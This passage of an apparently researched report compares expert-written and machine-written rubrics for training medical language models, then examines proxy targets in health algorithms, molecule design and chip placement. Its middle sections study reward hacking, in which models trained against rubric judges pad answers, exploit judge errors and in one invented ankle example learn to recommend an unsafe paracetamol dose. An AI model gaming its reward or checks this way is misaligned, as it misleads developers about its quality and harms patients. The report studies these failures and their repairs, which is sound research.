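The best of the writers without references came within 0.6 points of the physicians' criteria in the earlier comparison, though these models trained on about 4,000 conversations instead of 3,500. Seeing a reference answer added 3.5 points for o3-mini, more than the gap between the weakest and strongest writers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably write better criteria. It is unknown whether a current model would gain as much from a clinician's answer, because ClinAlign, which used a newer writer, always supplied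 the physicians' choice.

### Condensing what physicians wrote

Language models can also condense criteria that physicians have already written. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, clustered HealthBench's criteria for tasks such as writing clinical notes and refined the clusters with experts into 29 general criteria. For each question, a model rates how relevant each criterion is and keeps the relevant ones, 11.5 on average.

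Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards and tested it against HealthBench's own physician-written criteria. The model scored 0.278 out of 1 when the reward was based on a single instruction to follow the user's request, 0.321 with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question, and 0.345 with the 29 condensed criteria. The last two scores differ by 2.4 percentage points, similar to the 2.8 points that separated physicians' criteria from machine-written ones in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Yang and colleagues call their method competitive with training on the original physician-written criteria, but they show that comparison only in a chart.

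They also contrast their two experts, who worked over several weeks, with the 262 physicians who spent 11 months on HealthBench. This overstates how much expert time they saved, because the 29 criteria summarise what those physicians wrote. Summarising can also remove clinical context. One of the 29 criteria is that the answer should provide a combination therapy. That must have been sound advice for some patients, but as a general rule it would reward prescribing two drugs where one is enough. The relevance filter has to catch every such case, and it agrees with the physicians' own assignment of criteria 83% of the time.

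### How closely machine-written criteria resemble an expert's

Some developers compare the criteria themselves instead of training models on both kinds. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on the Chinese company Baichuan's medical model, describes a separate model that writes rubrics during training. The team first relied on prompting alone, but the resulting rubrics were too uniform and sometimes missed a case's central points. So the team brought in clinicians, who defined what to assess, chose the best machine-written candidates for each case, and gave each a weight between −10 and +10. Language models expanded these examples into a larger set, which the team used to train the rubric generator.

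To check the generator, clinicians chose the most suitable criteria for 100 cases from a list of machine-written candidates, and the generator wrote its own criteria for the same cases. GPT-4.1 compared the two and found them consistent 92.7% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the generator can replace clinicians than the figure suggests, because two criteria counted as consistent if they concerned the same dimension, such as treatment or communication. For the haemophilia patient, "mentions fluid resuscitation" and "recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose" both concern treatment, so a generator that wrote the first where a physician had chosen the second could pass the check. The check also could not reveal a point that was missing from all the candidates, since the clinicians chose only from that list.

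*RubricRAG* (2026) made a stricter comparison, measuring how closely machine-written rubrics matched the human-written ones in HealthBench and in a benchmark of research tasks. When the models were given no example rubrics, theirs matched poorly in wording and only moderately in meaning. They captured the general intent but missed fine-grained clinical criteria. Giving the models rubrics for similar questions made the text sound more human but did not bring the content closer to the same degree.

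In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts directly rated rubrics for 60 tasks in which software agents use websites and other tools. Machine-written rubrics averaged 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5 on three qualities, and expert-designed ones 4.4 to 4.6. Generic rubrics scored 1.6 for completeness. The machine-written rubrics were weaker than the expert ones mainly on edge cases, such as what an agent should do when a website requires proof that the visitor is human or limits the number of requests. In medicine, where the equivalents would be rare presentations, such gaps would be more serious.

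### Criteria built by web research

If a language model writes weaker criteria because it lacks facts, it could look them up. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) have a model search the web over several rounds for each training question, collect facts, requirements and common mistakes, and turn them into a rubric of yes-or-no conditions. An answer's reward is the share of conditions it meets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions, with rubrics written by GPT-5, by Google's Gemini, or by the model itself, which rewrote its rubrics after each round of training.

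The comparison rubrics came with the training questions. The first three benchmarks in the table test open-ended research, and the last three are multiple-choice exams.

| Benchmark | Rubrics supplied with the questions | GPT-5 | Gemini | The model itself, third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 73.2 | 73.7 | 71.7 | 72.4 |
| DeepResearchBench | 42.6 | 43.0 | 41.5 | 39.5 |
| LocalSearchBench | 37.1 | 37.1 | 40.0 | 36.4 |
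| GPQA | 54.3 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 55.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| MMLU | 81.0 | 80.3 | 83.8 | 85.3 |

On every benchmark, some researched rubrics did better than the supplied ones, though no single source won on all of them. On the research tasks, where rubrics matter most, GPT-5's lead was half a point or less. The supplied rubrics were not all written by experts, although the researchers describe them as expert-authored. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote two of the four collections they come from, the medical and scientific sets from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The experiment therefore compares researched machine-written rubrics with a mixture of physician-written and unresearched machine-written ones, which makes it weaker evidence against experts than the researchers' description suggests.

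The researchers attribute GPT-5's results partly to the style of its rubrics. These average 24 conditions of about five words each, against nine conditions of 27 words in the supplied sets, and 96% of them count as verifiable, against 2% of the supplied ones. A rubric counts as verifiable if it contains a numerical threshold, meaning a comparison sign followed by a digit. "Calls for help within two sentences" therefore does not count, although any reader can check it.

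In the second round, the model's own rubric on whether artificial turf can damage the lungs gave credit for citing declines in lung capacity of 0.039 litres a year in athletes and 0.12 in workers. If such a figure is wrong or belongs to a different exposure, training rewards the mistake, as happened with the faulty reference queries in Zhu and colleagues' SQL data. Searching the web supplies facts that a model lacks, but a toxicologist would also know which ones are relevant. Reward hacking also sets in if the model trains on its own rubrics for too many rounds.

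### The comparison that is still missing

A clean test would train copies of one model on the same questions, some with criteria that experts wrote without machine drafts and others with criteria that a language model wrote without rankings, reference answers or expert examples. Experts would then compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. No 2026 study found so far does all of this.

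The closest recent studies don't directly compare training on expert-written rubrics with training on machine-written ones. *Rubricon* (2026) trains the same model on two sets of machine-written rubrics, then has a language model score the results against physicians' criteria for 500 held-out HealthBench conversations. *RubricArmor* (2026) also compares machine-written rubrics with one another, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which accompanies a dataset from the data vendor Surge AI, reports substantial gains from training on expert-written rubrics. Those gains show that such rubrics work as rewards, but they are little evidence of whether cheaper ones would work as well.

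The missing step, a blind comparison by physicians of answers from models trained on each kind of criteria, would not cost much. If physicians preferred one model's answers 55% of the time, about 780 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. With three physicians spending five minutes each on every comparison, the work would take 195 hours. That would cost under $5,000 at ClinAlign's rate of $24 an hour, or under $30,000 at $150 an hour. HealthBench already supplies the physician-written criteria, so most of the remaining expense would be computing, including several training runs for each set of criteria to separate a real difference from chance.

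## What happens when a model is trained hard against a rubric

A rubric-based test can overstate the quality of a model that was trained on rubrics. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this effect by checking whether the judge that supplied the reward applied the criteria correctly, and whether answers that met more criteria were better answers.

### One judge gives the reward and three others check it

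The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. A single judge model scored the answers, and Qwen learned only from those scores. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded Qwen's answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics. Because only the judge differed, any gap between the training judge's scores and the panel's came from the judging.

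One run of the experiment used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% and wrongly credited 4.8%.

To see what training did with these errors, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge credited at one check but had not credited at the check before, and calculated

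share of new credits that are wrong = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Here w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject the credit and 0 otherwise.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong new credits, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong new credits, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
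| HealthBench before medical training | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Best HealthBench score | 29.3 (step 200) | 31.9 (step 350) |
| HealthBench at step 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

GRPO also reinforces answers that score well by mistake, so a judge that wrongly credits one criterion in ten trains the model to repeat whatever caused the mistake. In larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly also rose by about 25 percentage points.

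The 65% covers only new credits, so it does not mean that two thirds of the reward was false. The share would also rise somewhat as the model ran out of real improvements, even if the judge kept making mistakes at a steady rate. The loss appears moderate on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 did the grading. After its peak, the model trained with the weak judge lost 1.5 points, about 19% of its gain (the paper reports 25%, which does not match its own scores), and finished 6.3 points above its starting level. It missed a larger improvement, since the same model reached 31.6 when trained with the strong judge. The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen no reason to stop.

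Language models then sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36.0%, the judge had credited an answer that met only some parts of a criterion, as with the haemophilia criterion, which requires both clotting factor and a dose. In 34.6%, it had inferred something the answer did not state. In the remaining 29.4%, it had matched too loosely, for example by crediting an answer on the right topic when the criterion required a precise claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions.

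### When the judge is right and the answer is still worse

A better judge did not solve the whole problem. The panel of three models compared answers to 500 questions from the original medical model and the version trained with the strong judge, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel reached a decision both times on 432 questions. It preferred the trained model on 373 of them with the rubric, and the original on 355 without it. (The paper's text gives slightly different shares, 85.8% and 78.4%.) On 304 of the 432 questions, about 70%, the panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubric and the original when it didn't.

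The panel also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On the correctness scale, 5 means one or two minor errors and 3 means three or four wrong claims. Training moved the model about halfway from the first level to the second, and its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

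The judges without a rubric were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is sensible for medical advice, but it means the instructions partly determined the result. The objection applies less to the separate scores for correctness and completeness than to the overall preference.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers are the clearest example. The model met 25.6% of the criteria for them before training and 60.4% afterwards, yet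 its safety rating fell a little.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. For a given question, answers that met more "contain" criteria were longer and included more wrong claims, but about the same proportion of their claims were wrong, so the model seems to have added errors mainly by saying more.

### A long wrong answer that beats a short correct one

This can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes. In an invented example, a man with a twisted, swollen ankle who can still walk asks what to do. The rubric has six criteria, and each rewards the answer for mentioning a particular point.

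| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the injury is probably a sprain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Advises rest, elevation and a bandage | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lists signs that call for an X-ray | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Discusses exercises for recovery | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Discusses pain relief | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Discusses the return to sport | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Reward | 25 | 15/25 = 0.60 | 25/25 = 1.00 |

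The short answer is entirely correct. The long answer covers all six points, but it recommends taking eight grams of paracetamol a day, twice the usual adult maximum, and running again the next morning. The judge is right to credit it for pain relief and the return to sport, since it discusses both. If a group of four attempts contains two short answers and two long ones like these, GRPO gives each short answer an advantage of −1 and each long answer +1, so the model learns to recommend the overdose.

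Changing the weights cannot help, because an answer that meets every criterion scores 1.00 under any weights. The rubric needs a criterion with negative points, such as "recommends an unsafe dose". With a penalty of 5, the reward formula from the start of the report gives the short answer 20/30 = 0.67 and the long one 25/30 = 0.83. With a penalty of 10, the two tie at 25/35. The short answer scores higher only if the penalty exceeds the 10 points that the long answer collects for its extra topics, so whoever writes the criterion has to know both that the dose is dangerous and how the points add up.

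### Is the list at fault, or the adding up?

In September 2026, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reported a larger reversal and attributed it to the addition. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage, the score on the criteria written for each individual question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on the physicians' 34 consensus criteria, which concern matters such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria that applied.

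The size of the drop depends on the judge. It was 28.1 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another, but only 8.2 points when scored by a judge from the same family as the one that gave the reward. Two judges without any rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of the pairs it could decide and the other in 94%. In creative and other writing, both almost always preferred the trained model, so the harm depends on the task.

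The researchers also tested the reward before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more item from the checklist, without analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it. A paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so the effects of the deletion and the added test are no larger than noise. A developer could run this check before training, but only someone with medical knowledge can say which recommendation matters most and which test is unnecessary.

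They then varied one thing at a time.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up as usual | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same, with critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| The same, plus one criterion on answering what was asked | 34.2 | 33.7 |
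| Original criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, but one overall mark from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric plus the criterion on answering what was asked | 43.1 | 35.3 |

In ProRubric, the researchers' own method, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or planning the tests, and rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends with a condition for failure. An answer earns points for a group only if it meets all the group's requirements and avoids the failure condition. Extra advice can therefore no longer make up for an omission in the same group, though it can still make up for one in another group.

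These results support the researchers' view that adding up criteria does harm. With the wording unchanged, grouping the criteria recovered about 32% of the lost appropriateness, and using a single overall mark recovered about 38%. But adding one missing criterion, with the points still summed in the same way, recovered 29%, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation equally well. The two remedies together recovered about 61%. Incomplete lists and the way their points are added both seem to contribute to the loss, and neither seems to account for all of it.

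The ankle example shows why grouping is not enough on its own. Suppose the sprain and the X-ray signs form one group worth 10 points, and the four care criteria form another worth 15. The long answer still earns full marks, while the short one drops to 10/25 because it leaves out part of the care group. If the care group also fails whenever the advice is unsafe, the long answer drops to 10/25 too, but applying that rule still requires a person or model that knows eight grams is unsafe.

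The experiment also trained a model without any reward, by having it imitate the best of six sample answers to each question, as ranked by the rubric. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score of 35.1 was about the same as ProRubric's 34.7. These scores may partly reflect the quality of the answers it copied, and the model got worse at some medical and science exams. Still, a rubric may be good enough to choose among six answers but not to optimise against for hundreds of steps.

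Stopping training earlier would not have prevented this fall, because in repeat runs appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. By contrast, the damage from Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge showed on HealthBench only after step 200. A penalty for moving away from the original model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but only when it was strong enough to almost stop the model from learning.

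### Repairs

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this kind of hacking as overfitting to one fixed version of the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies the rubric by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at every step before calculating the reward. It uses the same remaining criteria for every answer to a question so that the scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion then earns points only some of the time.

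The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, check the results on the hard subset of HealthBench. With no criteria removed from the rubric, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. With half the criteria removed, it averaged 30.1% over the same steps. On a science benchmark, removing criteria raised the late average from 50.4% to 57.4%. Scores still declined after their peak when criteria were removed, but more slowly. Removing 60% of the criteria did worse than removing none, and the researchers ran each setting only once.

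Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement twice and each copy has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear in only 25% of steps. Removing similar criteria together improved the results further.

Randomly removing criteria makes it harder for the model to exploit a judge's habits, but it cannot add a criterion the rubric lacks. In the ankle example, the long answer scores 1.00 on every possible subset of the criteria, so the short answer can at best tie with it.

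Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing criteria before training starts. One language model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but contains a serious defect, such as naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. Another model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses points. This repeats for up to seven rounds. The resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, against 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. The number of criteria barely grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 in one test), so the gain came mostly from more precise wording. Models trained on the improved rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

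The test sets covered knowledge, mathematics, code, chat and safety, and the training questions came from ordinary chatbot use. In medicine, the method would find the overdose only if the attacking model generated it and the confirming model flagged it. The researchers warn that the confirming model's mistakes can pass into the revised rubric. A physician could do the confirming instead, without writing any criteria.

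### Which expertise each failure needs

A training specialist can do most of what is needed against judge errors. She can pay for a stronger judge, or split criteria that make two demands, since the judge's acceptance of one of two required conditions accounted for 32.9% of all wrong credits. Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when to stop that uses no outside judge. They give the model the rubric, let it write ten answers to each question, and measure how probable those answers would be if it had not seen the rubric:

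gap = average of [log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it]

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In every main run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But because the gap measures closeness to the rubric, it cannot show that the rubric is incomplete.

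Domain experts still have to check how accurate the judge is. Compared with medical experts' verdicts on about 3,200 pairs of answers and criteria, the weak judge scored 76.3 out of 100 on an accuracy measure and the strong one scored 80.2. The answers came from older models that had not been trained against the judge. Training against the two judges produced very different results despite the four-point gap, so a specialist who compares judges only on ordinary answers could easily pick the weak one because it is cheaper.

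Omissions call for domain expertise only if practitioners would have thought of the missing criterion beforehand. Neither study can settle this, because both trained their medical models on rubrics from RubricHub, as did *Rubric Dropout*. Mahmoud and colleagues describe RubricHub's rubrics as generated automatically from reference answers, and *Rubric Armor* also classes them as machine-written. The criteria carried no negative weights in their experiments. The prompt that produced ProRubric's groups mentions "an expert-reviewed reference rubric", but the model received the same list again in that place. The reversals therefore show what happens when a model trains on machine-written criteria.

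These studies use physicians' criteria only for testing, where the criteria have some advantage. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content, against RubricHub's 8.6%. In their criteria for the feverish baby, the physicians warned against an emergency referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care, a failure that RubricHub's rubrics did not prevent. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench's questions, verdicts based on the physicians' criteria matched the panel's judgement without a rubric on 58.5% of questions. Verdicts based on RubricHub's criteria matched it on only 27.8% of RubricHub's own questions.

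But the physicians did not foresee everything. Their criteria still favoured the trained model on 487 of 718 questions, while the panel without a rubric preferred the original on 407. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that developers now subtract points for long answers when they report HealthBench results, which they would hardly need to do if the criteria already dealt with padding. Recognising that an answer should be short and to the point also takes no medical training. The criterion that recovered 29% of the lost appropriateness required little more than that, and the judge applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the cases in which the judge had failed the original model's answers on this criterion, and found about half of the failures unjustified.

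Medical knowledge matters more for catching the errors in long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric writer can list what an answer should include but not every way it might mislead. A physician might anticipate an answer that recommends too much paracetamol but not one that advises running the next morning. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers both, but the judge needs medical knowledge to apply it.

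A blind comparison by physicians that included the untrained model's answers would show whether expert-written criteria prevent the reversal or only reduce it.

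## Measurable targets that miss what practitioners want: medicine, molecules, chips and code

A developer who distrusts rubrics and model judges can instead use a number that a program can calculate. This removes disputes over the wording of criteria and the risk that a judge will misread them. But someone still has to choose the number, and it is usually a proxy for something harder to measure. Researchers in medicine, drug design, chip design and software have checked such numbers against what practitioners wanted. In several cases, experts in the field had chosen the number or had relied on it for years.

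### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to rank the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used ranking system gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The system had learned from insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, and it did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for a decision.

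The program predicted costs well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, because poverty, mistrust and unequal treatment keep Black patients from care they need. If equally ill patients had received equal scores, the Black share of the automatic group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

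The researchers then trained three new predictors on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each predictor ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
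| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each target is defensible and the three sets of predictions are highly correlated, but the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

Other developers also predicted costs. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used programs of this kind, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools. Predicting costs was a reasonable choice, since one aim of the care programmes is to save money, and insurers already record costs precisely. But the developers could have learned of the problem from existing research. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that less is spent on Black patients with the same needs.

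Doctors who saw the scores corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the most predicted illness in each band.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace future cost as the target with an index that combined cost and health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that producing better targets requires a deep understanding of the domain and the ability to find the right data and experiment. Their team combined public health, emergency medicine, health policy and economics.

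The case has since become the standard example of label bias, the error that comes from training a model on a flawed proxy. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* asks developers whether their target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. But *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* says such tools still often predict spending. It also shows that giving a model more information can make it worse when the target is flawed. For example, patients who live near a specialist clinic may run up higher bills without being sicker. A model given their addresses will predict their costs more accurately but their needs less accurately.

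### Survival after sepsis

Survival is a harder target to criticise. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can shut down the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they differ over how much of each to give. In 2018 a team that included intensive care doctors published the AI Clinician, a system that learned doses from past patients' records and aimed to maximise the number of patients alive after 90 days. Its creators, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, explained it further in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), partly because the work bridged two very different academic communities, intensive care and machine learning.

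According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), the system sorts patients' conditions into 750 states and estimates which of 25 treatments reduces mortality most in each state. Each treatment combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. Doctors seldom or never used many of the 18,750 possible pairs of state and treatment.

Suppose 200 past patients were in the same state. Doctors gave 190 of them the usual dose, and 30% died. They gave the other ten an unusually high dose, and two died. The high dose appears to cut mortality from 30% to 20%, so a system that maximises survival will recommend it. But even if the high dose made no difference, two or fewer deaths among ten patients would occur 38% of the time. The doctors may also have chosen those ten for a reason missing from the records.

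Clinicians have found such problems by examining individual recommendations. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), researchers picked out cases where a sepsis policy learned in this way was surprisingly aggressive or optimistic, and clinicians compared its simulated course of treatment with what had happened in hospital. The policy tended to recommend high vasopressor doses, possibly because of small samples. In the simulations, some patients also went home while still on vasopressors, which is clinically implausible.

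In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians treated cases while seeing the AI Clinician's advice. They often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) found that knowing which treatment a patient received hardly improved predictions of how the illness would develop. This is perhaps because doctors treat similar patients too similarly for the records to show what a different dose would have done, a problem that better algorithms may not fix.

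Here the practitioners chose a target that nobody disputes. The problem was using it to judge individual doses, because one outcome at 90 days has to account for every decision over several days, and the records cover only the decisions that doctors were willing to make. A statistician could have predicted that weakness without medical training, but clinicians were needed to recognise that particular recommendations were implausible.

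### Molecules that score well because they are long

A drug has to dissolve in blood and also pass through fatty membranes, so chemists measure how a compound divides between octanol, an oily liquid, and water. LogP is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of its concentrations in the two, so a compound with a logP of 3 is a thousand times more concentrated in octanol. Programs can estimate logP from a molecule's structure in a fraction of a second, which makes it convenient for testing software that designs molecules. Many groups adopted this test after Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues, a team of chemists and computer scientists, popularised it in 2018.

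Plain logP is easy to exploit. *Accelerating Bayesian Optimization for Biological Sequence Design with Denoising Autoencoders* (2022) points out that maximising it reduces trivially to finding long hydrocarbon chains. Researchers therefore subtract two penalties. *Guiding Deep Molecular Optimization with Genetic Exploration* (2020) gives the formula:

penalised logP = logP − synthetic accessibility − ring penalty

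Two chemists at the drug company Novartis devised the synthetic accessibility score, which runs from 1 (easy to make) to 10 (very hard). The ring penalty discourages unrealistically large rings. Some versions rescale each term, but they have the same weakness.

The penalties fail because the usual method of estimating logP adds a fixed amount for each atom. In a simple hydrocarbon chain, each carbon atom contributes 0.1441 and each hydrogen atom 0.1230. Each additional link is a carbon with two hydrogens, so it adds 0.1441 + 2 × 0.1230 = 0.39.

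| Chain | Formula | Estimated logP |
|---|---|---|
| 6 carbons | C₆H₁₄ | 2.6 |
| 16 carbons | C₁₆H₃₄ | 6.5 |
| 30 carbons | C₃₀H₆₂ | 11.9 |
| 60 carbons | C₆₀H₁₂₂ | 23.7 |

The first of these is hexane, a solvent, and the third is a typical component of candle wax. None is a plausible drug, and medicinal chemists commonly treat a logP above 5 as a warning sign, as a rule of thumb. The ring penalty is zero because the chain has no rings. The synthesis penalty can rise by at most 9 points, which 24 more carbons would outweigh, and in practice it stays low because a plain chain is simple to make. The formula therefore has no maximum, and a program can keep improving its score by adding carbon.

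Molecular optimisers have repeatedly reached high scores by generating long chains of atoms. The generator in *Guiding Deep Molecular Optimization with Genetic Exploration* produced long chains of sulphur, as other groups' methods had. According to *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021), many models raise the score without keeping their molecules similar to those in the training data. *Multi-view deep learning based molecule design and structural optimization* (2022) presents penalised logP as a remedy for the long chains that plain logP favours, but its own high-scoring molecules are long-chain alkanes.

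Published records for molecule generators depend as much on the rules as on the methods. *Molecule Design by Latent Prompt Transformer* (2024) lists the best penalised logP of several generators. Two that had a length limit reached 7.98 and 11.8, while MARS, which had no limit, reached 45.0. On a separate measure of resemblance to known drugs, which cannot exceed 1, all three scored 0.948. Judged by penalised logP alone, MARS would look like an enormous advance.

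Researchers kept using penalised logP long after its flaw was known. *Keeping it Simple* (2021) calls it one of the most widely used benchmarks for searching chemical space. Much of the criticism came from researchers who build molecule generators and saw the flaw in their own output. Some now cap the length of the molecules, and others combine several measures. *TRACE* (2026) used penalised logP only as a diagnostic and limited every method to 60 atoms, not counting hydrogen. After 1,000 evaluations, the best molecules from the two leading methods averaged 59.2 and 59.8 atoms. The cap limited the exploit, but the score still rewarded larger molecules.

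Developers have also moved to targets nearer to a drug's purpose, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. *Molecule Design by Latent Space Energy-Based Modeling and Gradual Distribution Shifting* (2023) reports that its generator found many more molecules with high affinity for two human proteins than earlier methods did. In such work, researchers usually estimate affinity with a docking program, which simulates how a molecule fits into a protein. Docking programs tend to favour larger molecules, because each extra atom can add a point of contact, so this target needs a limit on size too. A laboratory binding test, like the one Stocco and colleagues used for their proteins, is much harder to exploit but allows far fewer attempts.

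### Google's chip placement

Chip designers decide where to put a chip's large blocks, called macros, most of which are memory. The positions affect the chip's speed and power use. In 2021 researchers from Google Brain and Google's chip implementation team reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could choose the positions in under six hours, with results "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

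Finding out how fast a finished layout runs takes many hours of commercial software, so the method learned from a cheaper estimate, the proxy cost. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give its parts, which in their tests combine as

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

The model places the macros one by one, and after the last one, it receives the negative of this cost as its reward. Wirelength estimates how much wire the connections need, density measures crowding, and congestion measures competition for the channels that carry the wires. Chip designers have long used all three. The formula leaves out timing, which is whether signals arrive before the chip's next clock tick.

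The method also took shortcuts, such as grouping small components into clusters and dividing the chip into a coarse grid. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that these shortcuts did not significantly hurt the quality of the feedback. That finding does not show whether low wirelength, density and congestion lead to a good chip.

To test this, Cheng and colleagues took 30 placements of one design, all with a low proxy cost, and ran each through the full commercial process. The proxy cost had a rank correlation (where 1 means identical order) of 0.40 with final wire length, 0.32 with power, and 0.05 and 0.09 with the two measures of timing. A correlation of 0.40 means that the proxy and the finished chip agree on which of two placements is better about 70% of the time, while at 0.09 they agree barely more often than chance. With 30 placements, the margin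 of error is roughly 0.13 either way, so the correlations with timing could easily be zero.

The sample included only placements with a low proxy cost, which tends to weaken a correlation. The proxy cost may well separate terrible layouts from decent ones, but a model that has trained for days produces mostly decent layouts and has to rank those.

The consequences are clearest in BlackParrot, a processor in an older 45-nanometre technology and one of the larger test designs. Lower values are better in every column.

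| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (m) | Power (mW) | Total lateness of signals (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
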